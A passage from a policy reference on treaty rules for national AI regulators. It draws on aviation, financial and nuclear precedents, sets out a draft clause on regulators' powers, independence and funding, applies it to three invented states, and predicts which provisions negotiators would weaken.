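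An average assumes that strength in one area makes up for weakness in another. That is wrong for a regulator, because stopping a dangerous release takes several steps and all of them have to succeed. Suppose a regulator has a 90 percent chance of detecting the danger, a 90 percent chance of then issuing an order, and a 20 percent chance of keeping the order in force under political pressure. Its chance of stopping the release is

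0.9 × 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.16, or 16 percent.

A regulator with a two-thirds chance at each step has the same average but succeeds 30 percent of the time, nearly twice as often.

Setting a minimum score for each element avoids this problem. If the treaty required 60 percent in every element, B would pass and A would fail. A minimum for each element is also harder to manipulate than a total score. If negotiators added 20 easy questions about legal powers and A satisfied them all, its total would rise to 50 out of 60, or 83 percent, but its scores for dismissal and budget would stay at 17 percent.

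The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) already applies a strict rule of this kind to foreign aviation regulators. According to the FAA's *International Aviation Safety Assessment (IASA) Program*, a country must meet ICAO's standards in all eight elements to be rated Category 1, and failing in even one puts it in Category 2.

The drawback is that a single disputed answer can decide the outcome. With six questions in an element, each answer is worth about 17 points. If assessors changed one of B's answers on budget, its budget result would drop to 50 percent and it would fail. A state should therefore have a chance to reply before publication, as the FAA allows in its final discussions. Assessors should also publish the result for every element, so that a narrow failure does not look like a total one.

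### Advice and publicity

The mildest response to a failure is advice, often with training or money. It suits governments that want to comply but don't know how, and would be right for most failures in low-capacity states. It works slowly even in aviation, where ICAO has decades of experience. In 2025, ICAO's auditors recorded 2,862 new findings and closed 985.

Publicity adds pressure, especially when it concerns one urgent fault. ICAO issues its most serious finding, a "significant safety concern", when a state lets a company or person keep using a licence without meeting the minimum requirements, which creates an immediate risk to international aviation. The AI equivalent would be a regulator letting a developer keep selling a model that had failed the state's own safety tests.

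States tend to fix these faults. The African Civil Aviation Commission's *Abuja Safety Targets Gaps and Implementation Status* (2026) shows that the number in Africa fell from 15 in 2012 to three in 2025. Zimbabwe resolved its own in August 2026, according to ATCNews' *Zimbabwe successfully resolves its International Civil Aviation Organization Significant Safety Concerns (SSC)* (2026). The wider system improved less, and African states still averaged only 38 percent in 2025 for resolving safety problems in general. Governments may therefore be fixing what ICAO has publicised and leaving the rest.

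Good scores attract publicity too. The Oman Observer's *Oman ranked 5th globally for implementing air safety measures* reports that the country's ICAO score rose from 60 percent in 2020 to 96 percent, and its rank from 133rd to fifth. Pride is an incentive that takes little effort to create, but a government that cares mainly about its rank may concentrate on the questions that are easiest to satisfy.

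In Thailand, publicity and commercial pressure worked together. An ICAO audit in January 2015 found that the country reportedly met only 21 of 100 criteria, and ICAO then issued a significant safety concern, as described in Payload Asia's *ICAO officially issues an SSC against Thailand*. Japan and South Korea blocked new flights by Thai airlines. Within months, Thailand replaced its aviation department with a separate regulator and gave the airports that the department had run to another body. ICAO lifted the concern in 2017. The reform was close to what the nuclear treaty calls effective separation, although none of the eight elements is about separation.

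### Suspending benefits and closing markets

A treaty can also withdraw the benefits of membership. In April 2021 the parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention suspended Syria's right to vote and hold office in the OPCW, after investigators found that its air force had used chemical weapons. The FATF suspended Russia's membership in 2023. An AI treaty could take away a state's vote on technical thresholds or its seat on committees. The state should still receive warnings about dangerous models and be able to submit incident reports, because ending either would make everyone else less safe.

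Losing access to a market hurts more. Under a Category 2 rating, a country's airlines can keep their existing flights to the United States but can't add new ones or start selling seats jointly with US airlines. Mexico had this rating from May 2021 until September 2023, when it regained Category 1 (AviTrader, 2023).

Three years later Mexico is at risk again. An American audit found 21 gaps that Mexico must fix by December 2026, according to The Rio Times' *US Audit Flags 21 Gaps in Mexico Air Safety* (2026). El Imparcial's *México conserva la Categoría 1 de seguridad aérea* (2026) expects the final ruling in February 2027. Within days of these reports, Mexico's transport minister promised the aviation regulator a much larger budget and 100 more operational staff, according to airliners.de's *FAA-Herabstufung*. These are only promises so far, but few of the responses described here have produced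 an offer of staff and money so quickly. The relapse also suggests that a government's attention fades once the good rating returns, which is a reason to keep checking a regulator after it has passed.

The threat of a downgrade is stronger when more trade is at stake. When the FAA reviewed India's aviation regulator in November 2026, Air India was the only Indian airline flying directly to the United States, according to IANS's *FAA to audit India's aviation safety oversight framework this week* (2026). A downgrade would restrict that airline's growth in the United States but would not affect most of India's aviation.

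A country with poor enough grades from the FATF usually has about a year to improve before the FATF considers adding it to the "grey list", its public list of countries under increased monitoring. Listing carries no formal sanctions, but private banks abroad check payments to the country more carefully or avoid them. In a 2021 International Monetary Fund working paper covering 89 developing and emerging economies from 2000 to 2017, Kida and Paetzold estimated that listing reduced capital inflows by an average of 7.6 percent of GDP.

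The true effect may be smaller, since countries are often listed when investors already have other reasons to leave. An earlier study of bank payment messages by Collin, Cook and Soramäki found that listed countries received up to 10 percent fewer payments from abroad, with no change in the number they sent and limited evidence of an effect on trade. The cost falls on ordinary firms and migrants' families as well as the government. A penalty of that size would be hard to justify for a poor state with an understaffed AI office.

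In the EU, a court rather than a market enforces a government's duty to set up a regulator. The Digital Services Act, an EU law on online platforms, required each member state to name and empower a national coordinator by February 2024. In May 2025 the Commission took Czechia, Spain, Cyprus, Poland and Portugal to the EU Court of Justice for failing to do so. Spain and Poland were later slow to complete their AI authorities too. The Commission can use the same procedure for the AI Act, but it is slow. The Digital Services Act cases reached the court 15 months after the deadline, and because both laws are regulations, the court could fine a government only after a second case.

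### Certifying whole jurisdictions

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Robert Trager and co-authors, 2023) proposes linking trade to assessments of this kind. An international AI organisation would set minimum standards for oversight and certify states instead of companies or models. Each state would license and supervise its own developers, and the organisation would examine whether the state's system met the standards, much as ICAO does in aviation.

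Other states would penalise failure by banning imports of products that rely on AI from uncertified jurisdictions, and could also refuse to export specialised chips to those jurisdictions. A state might have to adopt both restrictions to earn its own certificate. Each new member would therefore enlarge the market closed to outsiders, and developers in an uncertified state would have a reason to lobby for a better regulator.

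The proposal is attractive because foreign inspectors need not supervise every company, governments keep control of their own regulators, and it borrows from existing arrangements. But the import ban would be difficult to apply. A car or an insurance policy may depend on AI at some stage without any visible sign, so customs officers would have to rely on companies' declarations about their suppliers. The proposal also covers only civilian AI, which gives a state whose regulator is failing a reason to describe its projects as military.

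Belfield's version relies more on chips. Many stages of the AI supply chain have only one to three companies worldwide, whereas each controlled nuclear good has between six and 59 manufacturers. A chip ban would therefore be easier to enforce than a ban on all products made with AI. But Belfield's proposed agency would promote AI research and share its benefits as well as monitor compliance. States have learned from nuclear governance to avoid combining these roles within their own governments. The assessors should at least belong to a separate body.

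### When a powerful state fails

Suppose the United States joins such a scheme. After *Trump v. Slaughter*, the assessors would likely conclude that its AI commissioners have no protection from dismissal. If they also rejected any substitute protection, the United States would fail the minimum for that element. All the other members would then have to stop buying American AI products, on which many of their banks, hospitals and software companies depend. Most governments would refuse. They would more likely change the standard, accept a weak substitute or postpone the decision.

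A chip ban would do little against the United States, because American companies design the most advanced AI chips. Taiwan manufactures them and a Dutch company makes essential equipment, but neither government is likely to join a boycott of the United States. Losing a certificate would hurt China less than it would hurt most countries, because American export controls already restrict China's supply of advanced chips.

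Existing regimes have the same weakness. The FAA's *International Aviation Safety Assessment (IASA) Program* (2025) lists Russia in Category 2 as of 18 April. That rating had little effect because American sanctions had already closed US airspace to Russian airlines. In 2016 FATF assessors gave the United States their lowest grade for preventing criminals from hiding behind companies, but its other grades were good enough to keep it off the grey list. The list has included rich financial centres, such as the United Arab Emirates from 2022 to 2024, but never the United States.

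A more realistic option is for other countries to stop relying on the failed regulator's decisions. They did this after the second Boeing 737 MAX crash, in March 2019, without having to declare the United States in breach of a treaty. China grounded the plane first, on 11 March, and the EU followed, while the FAA waited until 13 March. European regulators then did their own review and cleared the plane two months after the FAA did.

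For AI, a group of states could continue to admit American models but test each one before sale, at the developer's expense. Under the earlier assumptions, 12 full assessments a year would cost about $2.25 million in staff, plus computing. A developer could easily afford this, but the delay and the demand for deep access to its models would give it a reason to want a home regulator that other states trusted. Like any limit on market access, this testing requirement would have no effect if the developer never sold the model abroad.

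The treaty should also separate the assessment of a regulator from any penalty. An expert panel would publish its findings without a vote, and governments would then decide how to respond. A powerful state could probably block a penalty, but other countries would still know that its regulator had failed and could decide how far to trust the regulator's tests.

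## A draft clause tested on three states

Assessors can judge a regulator only against duties that its government has accepted, so the wording of those duties matters. The clause below is an illustration written for this reference, and no government or organisation has proposed it. The closest text in an existing draft is *Article IX* of the model treaty on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. It requires each party to "create or empower a domestic agency" that tells researchers which AI work the treaty restricts, penalises those who do it anyway, and gives researchers a secure way to report dangerous discoveries they make by accident. It has no rules on the agency's independence, staff or money.

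The clause defines a "host state" as a country where a frontier developer has its registered office, or from which its managers control it. Annex A assigns each party the basic, intermediate or full level of duty described earlier, with host states at the full level.

### The clause

> *Paragraph 1, establishment.* Each Party shall name a national regulator within one year of joining, establish it by law within three years and have it operating within four. A host state shall do all of this before it ratifies. In other states, from the day of joining, an existing public body shall have interim power to obtain information, receive incident reports and suspend a model's use.

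Because the dates are separate, a government cannot claim to have a working regulator when it has only named one. The word "before" matters most, because without it a host state could vote on the treaty's rules for years while having no control over its own developers.

> *Paragraph 2, powers.* The regulator of a host state shall have legal power to obtain information, test models, inspect sites, receive incident reports, order changes, impose penalties, exchange information with other regulators, and halt the training, testing, internal use or release of a model on safety grounds. These powers shall apply wherever the company trains the model. A halt shall take effect at once, with written reasons and a prompt appeal to a court. Other Parties shall confer the powers that Annex A lists for their level.

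A testing institute that needs the developer's consent would not satisfy this paragraph. If the paragraph omitted the word "internal", a developer could use its most dangerous model on its own computers for months before the regulator had any authority over it.

> *Paragraph 3, separation.* A ministry, agency or fund shall not appoint the regulator's head, set the regulator's budget or overrule the regulator's decisions if it promotes the AI industry, owns or finances a developer, or relies on a developer's models for its main work. Outside host states, a minister responsible for such a body may appoint the head and propose the budget, but shall not decide individual cases.

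Because the draft paragraph uses the word "overrule", assessors have to look for the person who can change a decision, whatever the organisation chart shows. The paragraph leaves out the nuclear treaty's softer phrase "appropriate steps".

> *Paragraph 4, protection from direction.* Nobody outside the regulator shall direct its decision on a particular model. Its head shall serve a single fixed term of at least five years, and the government may dismiss the head only for serious misconduct or incapacity. If a Party's constitution prevents one of these protections, the Party shall adopt a substitute that an independent panel finds equally effective. Every Party shall publish any instruction about a particular model, explain any early dismissal to the other Parties within seven days, and keep a halt in force until the regulator publishes its reasons for lifting it.

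The key word is "prevents", which limits substitutes to constitutional obstacles. The last sentence applies to everyone, including states with an approved substitute.

> *Paragraph 5, resources.* Every year the regulator shall use the method in Annex B to calculate the staff, computing power and secure premises it needs for its tasks. It shall publish the result alongside its filled and vacant posts. The Party shall provide the calculated resources.

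If the second sentence said "consider" instead of "provide", a government could publish the same shortage every year and still comply.

> *Paragraph 6, funding.* The Party shall pay the regulator's full cost in advance each year. The tax authority may later recover the cost from developers through a levy, and all fines shall go to the general treasury. An international fund shall help Parties that cannot meet the cost.

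Payment "in advance" means that the treasury, and not the regulator, loses money when a developer leaves or refuses to pay.

> *Paragraph 7, shared regulators.* A Party may assign tasks to a regional body or another Party's regulator, but it remains responsible for those tasks and shall keep at least one full-time officer who can suspend a model's use on its territory. Host states shall run the tests that such Parties request, up to the number in Annex A, and give them the full results.

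Because the state "remains" responsible, it cannot blame a regional body that it has failed to fund.

> *Paragraph 8, reporting and review.* Host states shall report on this clause every year, and other Parties every three years. Independent assessors shall choose which case files they read and which current and former staff they interview. They shall publish a score for each paragraph. A Party complies only if every score reaches the minimum in Annex C.

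"Choose" takes the selection of evidence out of the government's hands, and "every" rules out passing on an average.

### Three invented states

The table applies the clause to three invented states before any reform.

| Paragraph | Host state with four developers | Middle-income state with data centres | Small low-income state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Establishment | Meets | Meets | Fails: has only a contact point |
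| 2. Powers | Fails: no power over internal use | Fails: no power over data-centre customers | Fails: no legal powers |
| 3. Separation | Meets | Fails: the digital minister signs orders | Meets |
| 4. Direction | Fails: the president can dismiss any regulator | Fails: the minister can dismiss the head | Fails: the official has no protection |
| 5. Resources | Fails: nine staff short | Fails: no AI inspectors | Fails: one day of work a week |
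| 6. Funding | Meets | Meets | Fails: a donor pays, until next year |
| 7. Shared regulators | Meets | Fails: no agreement with a laboratory | Fails: nobody can suspend a model |
| 8. Reporting and review | Meets | Meets | Meets |

### The host state with four developers

This state has a five-member AI commission outside the ministries. The president appoints its members with the legislature's consent and can dismiss them at any time. The commission can stop a release, but it has no authority over how a developer uses its own unreleased model. It expects 20 full assessments, 12 inspections and 120 incident reports a year. That workload requires about 31 staff by the method described earlier, but the commission has 22.

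One amending law and about $2.25 million a year for nine more staff would probably be enough. The law would extend the power to halt so that it covers training, testing and internal use. It would also adopt the voting rule described earlier, so that every licence needs a vote from outside the president's party.

A milder limit on dismissal would be simpler, but it would not work under a constitution like the American one. In *Trump v. Slaughter*, the Supreme Court also rejected the argument that Congress may impose reasonable restrictions on dismissal. Since the law can't protect members from dismissal, the substitute has to control how the commission votes.

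The voting rule would not stop a president from dismissing the other party's members and nominating compliant people who belong to that party on paper. The legislature could refuse them, but the Congressional Research Service notes that withholding consent can leave a commission without a quorum. Developers waiting for licences would then press the president to nominate acceptable members, but the commission could not halt internal use in the meantime. The law should therefore let the chief of staff order a temporary halt when the commission cannot meet. The expert panel might still reasonably find this arrangement weaker than a fixed term.

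A one-party host state would need a different substitute. *Local detours on a narrow path*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, considers true regulatory independence unrealistic in China but thinks competence, transparency and oversight are plausible goals. Its example is civil nuclear power, where IAEA inspectors work alongside Chinese bodies that belong to party-led ministries. This is encouraging evidence that foreign inspectors could get access. It is weaker evidence that a regulator could refuse the party, because IAEA safeguards inspections only check what happens to nuclear material.

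In the host state, an assessor should ask for:

- ten licence files of the assessor's choice, with the staff's first drafts and each member's vote;
- a record of contacts between the president's office and the commission while those cases were open;
- the dates on which members and senior testers left;
- the log of incidents and near misses, with what the commission did about each.

An assessor should spend more time on the log than on the statute. The World Internet Conference, a body based in Beijing, scored 24 countries on 22 indicators of readiness for frontier AI risks in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026). Most had relatively well-prepared institutions and organisation, but fewer than 30 percent had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. The scores use public information up to 31 August 2026, so they could miss confidential systems.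 Even so, an assessor who looked mainly at institutions would be checking the area where governments already do best.

### The middle-income state with data centres

Three data centres in this country are large enough to put it at the intermediate level. Its telecoms regulator licenses the companies that own the data centres but has no power over the customers who rent the computers and train the models. The digital minister signs the regulator's orders and can dismiss its head, and also negotiates with companies that want to build more data centres.

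Many real governments would start from a similar position. Schwab and colleagues mapped twenty jurisdictions and found that four in five of the bodies governing general-purpose AI had mandates older than the technology.

The cheapest way to satisfy the clause is to amend the telecoms law so that the regulator can identify and inspect any customer training above the threshold in Annex A, and suspend the work if necessary. The regulator's head would sign the orders and have the fixed term and protection from dismissal in paragraph 4. The regulator would need about five staff to inspect each site four times a year and handle 20 incident reports. A foreign or regional laboratory could test models under a standing agreement.

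The regulator could stay under the digital minister, since the intermediate level does not require a new agency outside the ministry. If a company controlled from this country planned to train a frontier model, the country would become a host state and would have to remove the regulator from the minister's control.

An assessor should ask for the list of large customers and compare it with the data centres' electricity bills, since a long period of heavy use without a declared customer would need explaining. The inspectors' entry records and the past year's orders would show who enters the data centres and who signs the orders. The assessor should also read the government's investment contracts with the data-centre companies. A contract might promise compensation for new rules or limit inspectors' access, which could weaken the regulator even if the amended law looked sound.

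### The small low-income state

This country has no companies that build AI, but its banks, main hospital and tax office use foreign models. An official in the foreign ministry spends one day a week answering messages about the treaty. A donor pays for that day, and the grant ends next year.

The government could comply by moving the job to the central bank, making it full-time and passing a short law. The officer would work under the bank's governor, who already has a fixed term and legal protection from dismissal. The law would give the officer power to demand information, receive incident reports and suspend a model's use in any sector, including at the hospital. The international fund would pay most of the salary at first, and the national budget would cover the rest. A regional body could request tests on the country's behalf.

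The grounds for suspension need careful wording. Schwab and colleagues found that prohibitions in their sample covered uses of an AI system nearly four times as often as its capabilities. Under a rule about use, an officer has to wait for someone to cause harm. This country cannot test for dangerous capabilities itself, so its officer should be able to suspend a model when another party's regulator issues a warning. The law should also adopt the treaty's definition of a general-purpose model. Three-quarters of the binding instruments in the sample contained no definition at all, which invites disputes over whether the rules apply.

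An assessor would learn little from a long report by one person, but could check the employment contract and payslips to see whether the job is really full-time, and the most recent test request to see whether a host state had answered it. The best check would be an unannounced drill, in which the assessor sends the officer a mock warning late on a Friday and times how long the hospital and the banks take to confirm receipt.

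### What negotiators would weaken first

The drafts of the Council of Europe's AI convention are the best available guide, because its negotiators worked on the same kind of clause for two years.

The Council of Europe's *Zero Draft [Framework] Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2022) required "national supervisory authorities" that were independent, impartial and properly staffed. It also required states to create efficient procedures for banning an AI system, and it covered both public bodies and private companies. Six months later, the Council of Europe's *Revised Zero Draft [Framework] Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2023) dropped those procedures from the article on authorities. It also dropped a separate list of practices that every state had to ban, but it still called for states to make bans possible.

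In the July 2023 draft from the Council of Europe (2023), the "authorities" had become "mechanisms". They oversaw the treaty's duties only "as given effect by the Parties in their domestic legal system", so they would have little to oversee in a state that passed a weak law. By December, the article on oversight was nearly final, but square brackets, which usually mark unsettled text, still surrounded the duty to create a way of banning systems, protection for whistleblowers and a right to complain to the oversight body.

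The final Council of Europe text requires each state only to "assess the need for a moratorium or ban". It drops the article on whistleblowers, and people exercising their right to complain would now go to unspecified "competent authorities".

The requirements of independence and resources survived every draft, and the negotiators added "powers" and "expertise" in 2023. A government gives up little at signing by accepting general words like these. The provisions that could have stopped a particular system were weakened the most. A single negotiation about human rights is weak evidence for how governments would bargain over frontier AI, and the drafts do not record who asked for each change. But the changes fit the interests of host states, so a similar pattern seems likely in a frontier AI treaty.

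| Likely order | Provision | Probable replacement | What is lost | Where it could go |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Power to halt training, tests and internal use | A duty to consider whether a halt is needed | Control before release | Main text only |
| 2 | Limits on dismissal, with outside judgement of substitutes | Independence "in accordance with domestic law" | A common standard | Main text, with examples of substitutes in an annex |
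| 3 | Assessors' choice of files and witnesses | A report that the government writes | Most evidence of pressure | Main text, with questions and minimum scores in an annex |
| 4 | Duty to pay the calculated cost | "Adequate resources" | A figure that others can check | Main text, with the method in an annex |
| 5 | International fund and tests on request | Cooperation "as appropriate" | Help that poor states can count on | A later protocol |
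| 6 | Separation from promoters | "Appropriate steps" towards separation | A breach that others can prove | Main text only |
| 7 | Naming a regulator and reporting | Probably little change | Little | Main text, with the report's format in an annex |

The first concession would do the most damage, because no other paragraph lets the regulator stop a dangerous model. If host states refuse to let a regulator halt training or internal use, negotiators should at least keep the power to halt a release and require developers to notify the regulator before they use a new model internally. The regulator would then know about the danger, though it could only use persuasion until the release.

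The rules on publishing instructions and explaining dismissals are worth more in negotiations than the fixed term, because the other parties would still get a warning from them after the stronger protections were gone.

Host states might also try to narrow the clause through declarations and reservations, which attract less attention than changes to the main text. Under the Council of Europe's final text, a state can change its declaration on private companies at any time. A federal state can also make a reservation for subjects that belong to its regions and on which the constitution does not oblige them to legislate. The central government then need only inform the regions of the treaty's provisions and encourage them to act. If an AI treaty allowed the same reservation, a federal host state could comply even though neither level of government had the power to halt a release. The clause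 should require such a state to specify which level holds each power.

### Annexes and a later protocol

Drafters can move technical numbers out of the main text without losing much. Scher and colleagues expect many details of their draft to be set outside the agreement, as in nuclear non-proliferation, where each country settled its inspection arrangements with the IAEA. A common annex would be safer for AI, because a host state that negotiated alone could bargain for weaker inspections. The nuclear safety convention, adopted at the IAEA, has a simpler arrangement for reports. The parties agree on guidelines for the form of the reports and can revise those guidelines at a review meeting without amending the treaty.

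An unfinished annex can be dropped during negotiations. The first draft of the Council of Europe's convention had an appendix on assessing risks, which the parties could have revised by unanimous agreement, with changes taking effect 30 days after notification. But the appendix contained only the words "Under development", and the next draft left it out. Any amendment to the final convention needs every party's acceptance. Negotiators of an AI treaty should therefore finish the annexes before signature and state in the main text that a qualified majority can revise them. A unanimity rule would let a single host state block changes to the thresholds for its own developers.

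The international fund is the best candidate for a later protocol, because arguments about money could delay everything else. But a protocol binds only the states that ratify it, and rich states might never ratify this one after poor states had accepted their duties. The treaty could therefore delay the duty to employ a full-time officer until the fund makes its first payment. The interim powers in paragraph 1 cost almost nothing, so even the poorest states could confer them on the day they join.
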